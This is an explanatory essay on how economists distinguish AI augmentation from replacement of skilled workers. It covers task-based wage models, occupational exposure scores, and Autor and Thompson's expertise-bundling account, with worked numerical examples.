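# Automating tasks and automating decisions: how economists tell augmentation from replacement of skilled workers

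## Tasks, jobs and the decision role

Economists who study automation ask what happens to people's pay and employment when machines take over part of their work. For two centuries the machines mostly did physical or rule-bound work, such as spinning yarn, welding car bodies and adding up figures. Now that AI systems can write text and code, the question also applies to law, medicine, consulting and software, where workers train for years and use a good deal of discretion. Automating part of a worker's job may make that worker more valuable to an employer, or no longer needed. Economists disagree about which is more likely, partly because they use the same words for different things.

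In the 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a lawyer who loses 90% of the job to AI. The remaining tenth (understanding the client, testing a strategy) might grow to fill the day, because better and cheaper legal service brings in more clients. Or there might be less work for lawyers, and fewer lawyers doing it. One can't tell which will happen from the 90% figure without knowing what the remaining tenth consists of.

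A *task* is a unit of work that produces an output and could be assigned to a person or a machine, such as drafting a contract or reading a scan. A *job* is the set of tasks an employer pays one worker to do. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call tasks the building blocks of work and concede that they can be defined broadly or narrowly.

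*Automation* is the transfer of a task from people to machines. *Augmentation* is a change that raises the value of a worker's labour in the tasks the worker keeps. Working faster is not enough to raise that value. Acemoglu and colleagues call any tool that makes people more effective at what they already do "labor-augmenting", and they point out that such a tool does not necessarily raise anyone's pay. Output goes up, but prices may come down, and the worker can end up earning less.

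The *decision role* consists of choosing what work gets done, assigning it, and accepting or rejecting the result. *Execution* is carrying out a task once somebody has decided on it. Suppose a consultant produces a report for a client in ten hours. The consultant spends one hour specifying the report and assigning the work, six drafting, two checking the draft, and one talking to the client. The decision role takes three of these hours (specifying and assigning, then checking), and execution takes the six hours of drafting. The hour with the client involves both, because the consultant learns what the client wants and also explains the findings.

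### Four ways to divide the ten hours

Machines can change a job without taking over the deciding or the drafting. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an electrician who swaps a hand wire-stripper for an electric one. The installation goes faster, but the electrician still does every task. A faster laptop would be the equivalent for the consultant.

If a machine does only the drafting, the consultant still spends four hours on each report. She could finish two and a half reports in the time one used to take, if enough clients want them. If demand doesn't grow, a firm that had ten consultants needs only four. Google already writes software in roughly this way. By the company's own figure, AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The division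 of work between people and AI is also changing. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing engineers who now supervise teams of AI agents rather than prompting a model piece by piece.

The arithmetic assumes that a machine's draft takes no longer to check than a person's. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), a paper on the conditions for useful collaboration between people and AI agents, warns that gains in output lose their value when checking uses up the time saved. The consultant would reach that point if checking took eight hours instead of two.

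Suppose instead that software specifies, assigns and checks, and the person drafts. She keeps seven of her ten hours of work, so the change is milder when measured in hours, but she no longer has any say over what she makes or whether it is good enough. Ride-hailing is a familiar example of this kind of algorithmic management. An app matches drivers to passengers and maps the route, and people drive, although passengers do part of the checking when they rate the driver. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a hypothetical version for aircraft mechanics, in which a system with cameras and sensors on a hard hat guides untrained technicians through the work. They expect mechanics' pay to fall even if airlines hire more of them. But that system replaces the mechanic's know-how as well as directing the work, and it is the loss of the know-how that would lower pay. A consultant who lost only the assigning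 and checking would still need to know how to write the report.

Finally, machines may both decide and draft, which leaves the consultant with her hour of client work. Driverless taxi services such as Waymo go further, because software both assigns the trip and drives the car, with no driver to talk to the passenger.

### What economists call the decision role

Economists have no single term for it. They write about judgement, about problem solving by senior staff, or about decision authority.

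The term "judgement" comes largely from three economists at the University of Toronto. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate prediction, which means filling in missing information such as how likely a diagnosis is, from the decision that uses it. The decision also requires judgement, which means knowing what each outcome is worth, and so which action to take or which opportunity to pursue. When prediction becomes cheaper, firms sometimes automate the decision as well, and sometimes use the prediction to help a person decide better.

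Luis Garicano's 2000 model of the firm, which Autor (2026) summarises for his students in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, centres on problem solving. Less knowledgeable workers take on production and deal with routine problems. When they get stuck, they ask a more knowledgeable "solver", and each request uses up some of the solver's time. The workers at the bottom, rather than the senior solvers, pursue the opportunities, and the solvers handle only exceptions.

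Decision authority is the right to decide. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes formal authority, which belongs to the person the organisation chart puts in charge, from real authority, which belongs to the person whose choice takes effect. The same AI software supports a nurse's judgement if she receives its recommendation and can act on it, but may replace her judgement if the recommendation goes to her supervisor instead. The paper adds that a firm may leave a decision to a person even where AI is more accurate, because a worker who no longer decides has less reason to develop judgement.

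In a small law firm, one partner may supply the judgement, the problem-solving knowledge and the authority: she knows what the client cares about, solves the hard legal point and signs the brief. In larger organisations, someone may have some of these without the rest. A junior lawyer may understand the client better than the partner does but have no say. A manager may approve work she couldn't have done and can't really assess; *When Does AI Augment Work?* calls accountability incomplete when the responsible person lacks the information to reconstruct a decision. The decision role is closest to authority because it consists of acts (choosing, assigning, accepting). Performing them well takes judgement and problem-solving knowledge.

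Computer scientists make a similar distinction. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) sorts skills into execution and coordination, but leaves communication and decision-making out of its tests because it studies agents working alone. High scores on such tests are evidence about the six hours of drafting, but only weak evidence about the other four hours.

### Why automation and augmentation are not opposites

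Many writers treat automation and augmentation as a choice. Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for them. AI that augments workers, he argued, still lets them insist on a share of the value. He thought technologists, executives and policymakers had too much incentive to choose automation.

It is hard to see a choice between automation and augmentation in the ten-hour job, because a machine that automates the drafting also augments the consultant, provided her remaining hours become worth more. If the job is instead split between a senior who specifies, checks and sees the client and a junior who drafts, the machine does the same six hours of work, but it augments the senior and eliminates the junior's entire job.

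Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, use London taxis to argue against the dichotomy. Since 1865, drivers have had to pass the Knowledge, a test on the city's streets for which most studied three to four years. Digital maps now let anyone with a phone find their way around the city. The maps automated taxi drivers' rarest skill, and their wages fell. Combined with digital dispatch, the maps also let almost anyone with a car sell rides.

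In their model of the mechanism, output needs equal amounts of two tasks, a rare one that only skilled workers do well and a common one that anybody can do. Each worker has two hours. Before AI, a skilled worker spends an hour on each task and produces one unit, while everyone else is self-employed. If self-employment pays 0.2 an hour, an unskilled worker earns 0.4 and a skilled one earns between 0.4 and 1, depending on how scarce the skill is. AI then takes over the rare task, so every worker can put both hours into the common one. This would produce two units if separating the tasks lost no output. If the loss is 40%, output is 1.2 units, and if the AI costs 0.3 per unit, the worker keeps 0.84. The unskilled worker's income more than doubles, while a skilled worker who used to earn close to 1 is worse off.

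This depends on a large supply of people without the rare skill. If everyone already has it, adopting the same AI could lower wages from as much as 1, and there would be no workers without the skill to benefit. Agrawal and colleagues also leave open whether the AI's owners would have enough market power to keep the gain. People can also agree on the facts and judge them differently. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. They acknowledge that ride-hailing opened the occupation to many people, but decline to call it pro-worker because it made the drivers' expertise less valuable.

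A tool can also replace people even if nobody designed it to. A pulse oximeter, a small device that measures blood oxygen, lets a medical technician do alone what once required someone to draw the blood, a lab technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The device augments the technician but reduces the others' share of the work.

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats augmentation as partial automation, which puts both on a single scale. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for deciding which tasks to give to generative AI, reserves "automation" for cases where the system takes over initiative and intermediate decisions. Autor distinguishes automation, which removes expertise but may leave labour, from collaboration, which removes supporting tasks and leaves the expertise. Google's programmers count as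 augmented under the partial-automation definition. Under the *SCAN* definition, whether their work is automated depends on how much the coding agents now decide on their own.

### Measuring the split between deciding and executing

Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025) tried to quantify the distinction in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*. They split each skill that a job needs into a decision-level part (working out a solution) and an action-level part (carrying it out), and gave each part a difficulty between 0 and 1. Each worker, human or AI, has one ability for deciding and another for acting, and both decline as difficulty rises, with some random variation. The model adds up the errors across skills for each task, then across tasks for the whole job, which succeeds if the total stays below a threshold.

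A US Department of Labor database lists 18 skills for computer programmers and rates the difficulty of one of them, programming, at 0.70. Researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what share of that difficulty came from deciding. Its answer, 0.4, splits the rating into 0.28 for choosing the approach and 0.42 for writing the code. This division is finer than the one in the ten-hour job. Designing an algorithm counts as deciding, even though programmers do it during what looks like execution, so a machine that drafts code is already, in a sense, making decisions.

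The gains from pairing can be large in this model. In one simulation, two workers each have a 0.4 chance of success, one slightly better at deciding and the other at acting. When the model combines their strengths, they succeed almost every time. A small improvement in decision ability can also matter a lot. In an artificial job, raising it from 0.492 to 0.513 lifts the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. With the programmer data, it has to rise from 0.07 to 0.34 to produce the same increase.

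In *The Anatomy of Work in the Age of AI*, Vishnoi gives the example of Ada, an imagined software engineer whose tools write most of her code and whose job is now to decide what to build and whether it works. He argues that AI most helps people who decide well but execute badly, while those who execute well but decide badly need someone else to frame the problem. He concludes that people can delegate execution but not judgment.

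The model's data contain no evidence that AI is worse at deciding than at acting. The authors based its AI worker on test scores of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and gave it the same ability curve for both. When they simulate a human paired with an AI, they vary the AI's decision ability by hand, and once it passes the human's, the model assigns the decisions to the AI. They also don't split half of the 18 skills, treating each as all decision or all action. The model predicts accuracy but not time or cost, which an employer would need to know before hiring or dismissing anyone. It is useful for stating what one would have to measure.

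### Five views

Economists have used these distinctions to build five accounts of what AI does to skilled work. On the task view, machines take over tasks that people did, and occupations with many such tasks shrink unless cheaper output or new tasks create enough work to compensate. On the bundling view, the same amount of automation can raise or lower a worker's pay, depending on which tasks remain and how costly it is to separate them. Economists who hold the judgement view expect cheaper prediction and execution to make deciding more valuable. On the hierarchy view, the outcome depends on whether AI may complete a project alone or can only advise a person. On the substitution view, machines can take over the deciding as well, so moving from execution into the decision role gives a worker no lasting protection.

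## The task view: machines take over tasks and exposed occupations shrink

The task view began as an explanation of what computers had done to offices and factories. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual. A task is routine if a programmer can write down the steps. Adding up invoices is routine and cognitive, welding the same seam on every car is routine and manual, and persuading a client is cognitive but not routine. The three argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in non-routine ones.

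On this account, professionals were safe from automation because nobody could write down the rules they followed. Autor explains this limit to his students with a line from the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We know more than we can tell". A doctor may see that a patient is getting worse without being able to list the rules she is applying, so for a long time programmers could not write software to do the same.

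In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) built a more general model, which they extended in 2019 and 2022. Whether a person or a machine does a task in this model depends on what each would cost, and no kind of task is inherently reserved for people.

### Who does which task

In the model, production requires many tasks, and a firm assigns each one to the worker or machine that does it most cheaply. A worker's cost for a task is her hourly wage divided by the amount she gets done in an hour, and a machine's is its rental price divided by its output. If an associate on $100 an hour needs three hours to summarise a case file, and software produces an acceptable summary for $20, the firm uses the software, even if her summary would be better. If the software could interview witnesses more skilfully than she does, but an interview cost $400 in computing and $300 in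 her time, the firm would send the associate. People who lose tasks look for other work, and their pay falls until they are the cheapest option for some task, so part of the harm is lower pay rather than lost jobs.

Automation directly reduces the demand for labour, because the firm no longer needs the associate's three hours. This is called the displacement effect. But automation also lowers the firm's costs. If the firm passes on some of the saving, clients buy more, and the firm needs more people for the work machines don't do. The size of this productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose staff earn $100 for a task that a machine can do for $95. They lose $100 of work, and the firm has only $5 with which to lower prices. If the machine costs $10, staff still lose $100 of work, but the firm saves $90. So workers do worst when a machine is just good enough to replace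 them. Acemoglu and Restrepo called such machines "so-so" technologies in their 2019 article.

Technology can also create new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of electricians. Ethernet networks, fibre-optic cable and heating that responds to who is in the room made the wiring of buildings more complicated, so electricians needed expertise that had been irrelevant until then.

Acemoglu and Restrepo showed that, with a fixed stock of capital, automation lowers employment and labour's share of income and may lower wages, while new tasks have the opposite effect. In the full model, inventors choose which kind of technology to work on. Automation makes labour cheaper, which reduces the incentive to automate further and encourages inventors to create tasks that people can do. The two kinds of technology can stay in balance for a long time, but if capital becomes cheap enough relative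 to wages, automation continues until machines do everything. Even when balance returns, the adjustment may be slow or painful. In 2019 they attributed the slow growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

### What sets a group's wage

The 2022 version has many groups of workers, who differ in education, age and so on. The hourly wage of one group is

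w = (Y / L)^(1/λ) × A^((λ − 1)/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

Y is the economy's total output and L is the labour the group supplies. A is the group's general productivity, which rises when a tool makes its members faster at everything they do. Γ is the group's task share, the portion of all tasks that its members do more cheaply than machines or other people can, with more weight on tasks they are good at. λ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When λ is below 1, tasks complement each other, so more of one is of little use without more of the rest.

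If λ is 0.5, the exponents are 2, −1 and 2. If automation then takes away a tenth of a group's task share and raises total output by 3%, the group's wage changes by a factor of 1.03² × 0.9², or 0.86. That is a 14% loss, while a group that kept all its tasks gains 6%. Output would have to rise by 11% to leave the first group's wage unchanged. The equation also shows why a tool that only speeds people up may not raise their pay. If A rises by 10% and output stays the same, the wage falls by 9%. Output would have to grow by about 5% to offset that.

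Output growth on that scale is hard to get by automating a small part of the economy. Autor describes a calculation by the economists Jones and Tonetti of what would happen if AI made software production infinitely productive. Software is about 2% of US output. With the same λ of 0.5, total output would rise by only about 2%, because the other tasks would still limit it.

Displaced workers also compete for tasks that other groups were doing, so those groups' task shares shrink too. Using this framework, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to the falling relative wages of groups that specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. This is the best evidence for the task view, although it concerns industrial robots and office software rather than AI. It suggests that displacement can outweigh the productivity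 effect for decades.

In the equation, judgement is a task like any other. Knowing what a client wants, or whether a report is good enough, stays in Γ only as long as a person is the cheapest supplier. Jobs also have little role in the equation. Autor notes that in a simple task model with one type of labour, the distinction between tasks and jobs "has no bite", because it makes no difference which tasks one person does together.

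### The ten-hour job

In the earlier example of the consultant's report, if AI does the six hours of drafting at no cost, each report needs four hours of labour instead of ten. If the price is proportional to labour cost, it falls to 40% of its old level.

How many more reports clients then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity ε, sales grow by a factor of 0.4^(−ε). Labour demand is hours per report times the number of reports, so it changes by a factor of

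0.4 × 0.4^(−ε) = 0.4^(1 − ε)

| Elasticity | Labour demand if the price falls to 0.4 | Labour demand if the price falls only to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 0.68 |

A firm with ten consultants would end up with work for about six, ten or sixteen of them, depending on the elasticity of demand, even though the AI does the same six hours of work in each case. The break-even elasticity is 1 only if the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed. If the firm keeps half of the saving, the price falls only to 0.7 of its old level, and work shrinks even at an elasticity of 1.5. The elasticity would have to be about 2.6 to keep all ten consultants. The result is the same if the firm passes on the whole saving but labour was only half of its costs, as it might be for a business with expensive offices or insurance.

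These totals don't show which workers gain or lose. If a junior does the drafting and a senior on the same pay does the rest, demand for the junior's labour falls to zero at any elasticity. Demand for the senior's labour grows with the number of reports, by a factor of 1.58 at an elasticity of 0.5 and almost 4 at 1.5. In the wage equation, the junior's task share falls to zero, the senior's stays the same, and output rises. So the person who makes the decisions gains even when total demand for labour falls, provided that AI doesn't take over the decisions too.

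If AI does the specifying, assigning and checking, the consultant keeps only the client hour. The formula then gives 0.1^(1 − ε), which at an elasticity of 1.5 is 3.2 times as much work as before, assuming that the AI costs nothing. If it costs as much per report as one hour of labour, the price can't fall below a fifth of its old level, and the factor is only 1.1. The factor is zero when a machine can do the client hour more cheaply too, because elastic demand helps people only while there is some task they can do more cheaply than a machine.

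### From the model to a list of threatened occupations

Forecasting employment with the model requires knowing the elasticity of demand, the cost of the machines, the new tasks and the number of displaced people looking for work, all of which are hard to know in advance. It is much easier to estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that a machine could do, called the occupation's exposure, and to rank occupations by it. Using exposure as a forecast amounts to changing Γ in the wage equation while holding everything else constant.

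Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the best-known list of exposed occupations in 2013. They asked machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical classifier on official job descriptions to extend the labels to 702. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, mostly in transport, production, office support and services, and found that risk fell as pay and education rose.

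Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things, and a bookkeeper, for example, may spend much of the week talking to clients. When the three economists scored what individual workers did rather than whole occupations, the share of jobs at high risk across the rich countries of the OECD fell to roughly a tenth. Gupta and Kumar (2026) write in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* that economists have never settled the dispute, though most came to agree that they have to score tasks.

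Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans instead linked published advances in AI to the abilities that each occupation requires, such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. They found that office and professional work was more exposed than manual work. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues then had human annotators and GPT-4 score individual tasks by whether a large language model could halve the time needed without loss of quality. They found that about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and that exposure was highest in well-paid occupations that require a degree.

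In about ten years, the lists of exposed occupations went from lorry drivers and clerks to lawyers and analysts, because the technology had changed much more than the work. Frey and Osborne's experts were judging technology that still performed poorly on tasks nobody could specify. Language models learn from examples of finished work, so they can imitate a contract or a diagnosis without anyone writing down how to produce it. Professionals also do much of their work in text, which these models handle best. The change in the rankings is a reason for caution about any single list, since each one reflects the technology its makers were considering.

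### The current scores

Most recent scores come from language models, which rate thousands of tasks against a written scale. The ratings depend heavily on the model. When other researchers gave Eloundou and colleagues' exact instructions to three leading models in 2026, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

Gupta and Kumar tried to account for AI agents, which take a goal, choose their own tools and deliver a finished product. They argue that earlier scores were based on the assumption that people would always coordinate the automated pieces. A paralegal looked safe even with 80% of her tasks exposed, because somebody had to decide what to research first and when to ask the partner. An agent can make those decisions too. For each task in an occupation, they multiply the task's importance, AI's ability to do it, the chance of completing it without a human handover and the speed of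 local adoption. They then add up the results to score the occupation. They find that 93% of 236 occupations in finance, law, health, sales and office work will pass their threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco area by 2030. Judges are among the high scorers they single out, at between 0.43 and 0.47, well below their high-risk threshold of 0.65.

The forecast part depends little on the jobs themselves, because the adoption term is the same for every task in a given place and year. The formula raises that term from 0.60 to 0.91 in San Francisco between 2025 and 2030, which alone increases every score by half. In New York it reaches only 0.69, so an occupation that scores 0.40 in San Francisco scores 0.30 in New York and counts as low risk, even though the work and the AI are identical.

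The handover term depends on keywords. A task loses 25% of its mark if its description contains a word like "negotiate", and 30% if it contains a word like "diagnose". Using software to assign a patient to a billing category gets the 30% penalty, which is meant for legal accountability, because the category has "diagnosis" in its name. Consulting clients to resolve problems after a sale gets no penalty. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge such misses and tested a broader set of words.

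Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, took a more ambitious approach by putting the scores into a complete model of the labour market. They asked language models how far AI could automate each task, speed up the people who do it, or simplify it. Simplifying a task reduces the skill it requires, which helps weaker workers most. They estimated how skills affect pay from the careers of Americans whom a survey has followed since 1979. In their model, workers can retrain, change occupation and compete, and prices adjust in response.

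In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th falls by 24%. Automation and faster work account for most of the rise in wages. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality because it lets people into jobs they couldn't get before. Verbal skills lose the most value, and law degrees lose value too. The number of financial clerks and other administrative staff falls, but the fastest-growing occupations are often those whose relative pay falls most. An exposure ranking can't represent this combination of rising employment and falling relative pay because it gives each occupation a single number.

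The 28% gain in average wages, however, depends on everyone adopting AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add the costs of adoption, which are highest for less skilled workers, the gain shrinks to 0.3%, while inequality still falls by 15%. Because the wage forecast changes so much with one assumption, it gives little guidance on pay, though the forecast of who gains relative to whom is more robust.

### Testing the scores on 2.7 million tasks

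Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job advertisements and had eight language models rate what share of each task current AI could do. Average exposure across the workforce was 36%.

Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65% of the variation, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. A ranking by occupation omits nearly all of this variation. The usual American task list gives economists an exposure of 0.53, and the international one gives 0.61. The 2,818 economist posts in the Civil Service averaged 0.39 and varied widely.

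Variation within a role matters because two jobs can have the same average exposure but different prospects. If AI can do about half of every task in a job, there is little left to rebuild the job around. If it can do some tasks almost completely and others hardly at all, a person can concentrate on the others. Ledingham and colleagues label the first kind of highly exposed role "Displacement" and the second "Augmentation". Their average exposures are almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.47. The boundary between the labels is a convention. The researchers cut at quartiles, which puts 6% of staff in the Displacement group, but other cut-offs would put from 1% to 25% there. Gans makes the same point about averages and adds that an exposure score doesn't measure demand. In the ten-hour job, for example, the score is the same in every row of the table.

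The ratings were fairly consistent in order but not in level. Fifteen specialists who build and evaluate AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 of the tasks by hand, and their average correlated at 0.89 with the average of the eight models, though the specialists disagreed a good deal with each other. In a trial with one model, removing the numerical bands from the instructions lowered the scores by 13%. Older versions of two of the models rated tasks about 0.1 lower than their successors and ranked the roles differently. The scores therefore broadly match informed judgement, but they depend on the instructions used and on when they were produced.

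A more basic weakness is that the redesigned tasks were scored on their wording alone. The researchers used a language model to redesign 10,000 roles by replacing tasks that AI could do with new work for the postholder, and a separate model scored the replacements. Two-thirds of these involved reviewing, validating or checking AI output. They scored 0.52 on average, compared with 0.60 for the tasks they replaced. For 87% of the replacements, the scoring model's explanation cited a need for human judgement, approval or accountability. Ledingham and colleagues concede that some of the improvement may come from "putting a human in the loop on paper".

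If the consultant's job description changed from "draft reports" to "review AI-drafted reports", her exposure score would fall, however long the checking took and whether or not her firm still needed ten people to do it. The score also depends on the assumption that AI can't do the reviewing, which is what one would want to find out. Exposure scores are therefore least reliable for the decision role, where the word "review" tends to count as evidence of a lasting need for people.

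The same assumption runs through a second exercise, in which a language model removed one post from each of 80 teams. It never removed a senior post, although 54 of the teams had one. Junior posts fell by 14% and senior posts rose slightly. The reasons it gave most often were that the role had no accountability or authority to decide, and that its duties overlapped with colleagues' duties. No manager has checked whether the model's reorganisations are sensible. The exercise shows how easily the belief that making decisions protects workers gets into an analysis as a premise.

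The scores still have some use. After the release of ChatGPT, the Civil Service advertised fewer jobs in the more exposed occupations, about 10% fewer in the second year for a typical difference in exposure, though the researchers can't say that AI was the cause. Exposure scores seem to show where jobs are likely to change, but not whether those jobs will improve, shrink or disappear.

### Whether the direction of AI is a choice

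Exposure rankings treat AI as an outside force that takes over tasks in order of difficulty. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, however, inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues treated that choice as a matter for policy and argued for more "pro-worker" AI, meaning AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

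They imagine two AI systems for aircraft mechanics, an occupation of 161,000 people in the US with median pay of $79,000. One is the hard-hat system for untrained technicians. The other assists trained mechanics by analysing photographs and diagnostic data, recommending tests, completing the paperwork and creating practice cases like those in a flight simulator. Mechanics who use it still need experience, and can take on harder problems. Both systems would draw on much the same technical knowledge, and an exposure score computed from the mechanics' task list would be the same for both.

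The paper sorts technologies into five types, which correspond fairly well to the terms of the wage equation. Labour-augmenting tools raise A. Capital-augmenting tools make machines better at what they already do, which raises output. Automation shrinks a group's share of tasks. Expertise-levelling tools move tasks from specialists to people with less training, so the specialists' share shrinks and the other group's grows. New tasks enlarge a group's share, and the paper argues that only this type is unambiguously good for workers.

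It can be hard to tell which type a tool is. MIT Sloan, in a summary of the paper for managers, describes the search software that US patent examiners now use to find earlier inventions. If the software only makes the search faster, the patent office needs less of the examiners' time, but their judgement becomes more valuable if they use the time saved to analyse applications more deeply. The number of applications probably doesn't depend much on how quickly examiners search, so demand for their work is unlikely to grow unless the office decides it wants better examinations.

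Acemoglu and colleagues also give a technical reason why AI should be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement. A machine that works alone has to be almost flawless, since nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented numbers. A tool for an expert can be wrong fairly often and still help, because the expert catches the mistakes. This argument is persuasive for surgery but weaker where mistakes are easy to find. Gupta and Kumar imagine software that closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, while one person catches the remaining errors for fifty such systems. The firm then has no reason to keep fifty bookkeepers for the difficult fifth of the work. It still needs expertise, but it pays very few people for it. Falling error rates would weaken the argument further.

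Acemoglu and colleagues give three reasons why companies don't build more pro-worker AI, even if it is useful. These are the incentives of firms and developers, who expect to earn more from automating expertise than from extending it; path dependence; and an ideology among AI researchers in which machines surpassing all human abilities is the highest goal. Simon Johnson, an economist and co-author of the paper, told MIT Sloan that "Replacing people with machines is just too easy".

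Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition is confused. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads capabilities will usually make them less valuable. Universal schooling made literacy less valuable to people who could already read, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. He has a point about levelling, where the paper he criticizes seems to give a great deal of weight to incumbents' losses. But his objection is weaker for new tasks. In the wage equation, if a group's share of tasks grows while the number of people able to do the work stays the same, the group's wage rises, at least until others learn the new tasks.

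Gans's second objection is that the paper doesn't identify a market failure like the one that justifies taxing pollution. Its nine proposals include support for competition, more AI expertise in government, a voice for workers and looser occupational licensing. He describes them as a laundry list with no obvious link to a bias in technology, and he seems right about several of them. For example, the Hamilton Project, the Brookings programme that published the paper, presents protection against "expertise theft" as a way to give workers control over how others use their knowledge. This might change who gets paid without changing which technologies people build.

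The proposal to stop the tax code favouring capital over labour is different because it directly affects the cost comparison at the start of the model. Suppose a person does a task for $100, a machine does it for $105, and tax breaks on equipment are worth $10. The firm will buy the machine. The staff lose $100 of work, and society spends $5 more than it needed to. A tax system that treated people and machines alike would prevent that sort of automation, but it would not preserve the six hours of drafting work if AI can do it for almost nothing.

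## The bundling view: the effect depends on which tasks remain

In the task view's wage equation, the effect on a group's wage depends on the share of its tasks that it loses, and hardly on which tasks they are. Economists who hold the bundling view object that employers seldom buy tasks one at a time. An employer hires a person to do a bundle, a set of tasks that is costly to split between different workers or machines, and pays one wage for all of it. Taking a task out of the bundle changes what the employer needs from whoever does the rest.

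### Two kinds of clerk

In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson start with two office jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, computed prices and compiled inventories. Most of this work was routine, so the task view and the exposure rankings both imply that the two jobs should have fared about equally.

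Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers did not take over. Accounting clerks still solved problems and made decisions, which takes specialised knowledge, while inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which most people can do with little training.

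In their model, every task and every worker has a place on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker can do only tasks at or below her own level. An occupation combines generic tasks, which anybody can do, with expert ones, and each worker in it must do every task that machines don't. Expertise earns a premium because less expert workers can't enter the occupation. Once a machine can do a task, workers no longer need the expertise for it.

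Suppose an occupation consists of a generic task and two expert tasks, which require expertise of 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If workers are spread evenly along the scale, only the top 30% can enter. Automating either expert task removes one of the three tasks, but the effects on workers differ. If a machine takes over the 0.7 task, the entry requirement drops to 0.3 and 70% of workers qualify. Newcomers arrive, and existing workers' pay falls. If the machine takes over the 0.3 task instead, the same 30% have more time for the harder task and each produces more, and no newcomers can compete with them.

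On this account, a change in the expertise an occupation requires works like a change in labour supply, moving wages and employment in opposite directions, while a change in the number of tasks works like a change in labour demand, moving both in the same direction.

The argument explains the rise in inventory clerks better than the fall in accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson write that rising requirements shrink the pool of qualified people. But in their model, removing an easy task disqualifies nobody, because anyone who could do the hard task before can still do it. The occupation shrinks only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter, unless employers also add harder tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge the simpler explanation that clerks with computers did more bookkeeping than there was demand for. They exclude this from their model by assuming that demand for each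 occupation's output is elastic.

In the formal version, machines take over the easiest tasks first, so a skilled occupation benefits from automation as long as machines can't do its hardest task. Once they can, anyone can do the work that remains, and pay that may have risen for years collapses to the level of every other unskilled occupation.

### Measuring expertise from rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson used word frequencies to measure expertise without relying on anyone's opinion of which work is difficult. Specialised words are rare, and it is easy to predict the subject from them. "Grout", for example, nearly always has to do with tiling. They scored task descriptions using a guide to word frequency written for teachers, and found that occupations whose descriptions contain more specialised words pay more.

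They then compared the official American task lists of 1977 and 2018. The two lists often describe the same task in different words, so they converted each description into a set of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured the distance between every old task and every new one. If a task had no close counterpart in the other list, they counted it as removed or added. They matched the results to wages and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018.

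Relative wages fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. The opposite happened in occupations that gained expert tasks or lost inexpert ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, though their wages didn't fall. Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This hypothetical change predicted the actual changes in expertise, pay and employment. It also helps explain why routine office work shrank for decades without a general fall in its wages.

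The wage result is good evidence that it matters which tasks are removed, but the effect on wages may involve more than how hard an occupation is to enter. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026), which follows the task content of occupations over four decades, finds that occupations increasingly share tasks, and that pay grew more slowly where an occupation's tasks became less distinctive. This loss of distinctiveness partly accounts for the link between task changes and wages. Autor and Thompson look only within each occupation, so they would miss a task that lost its value because people in other jobs had started doing it.

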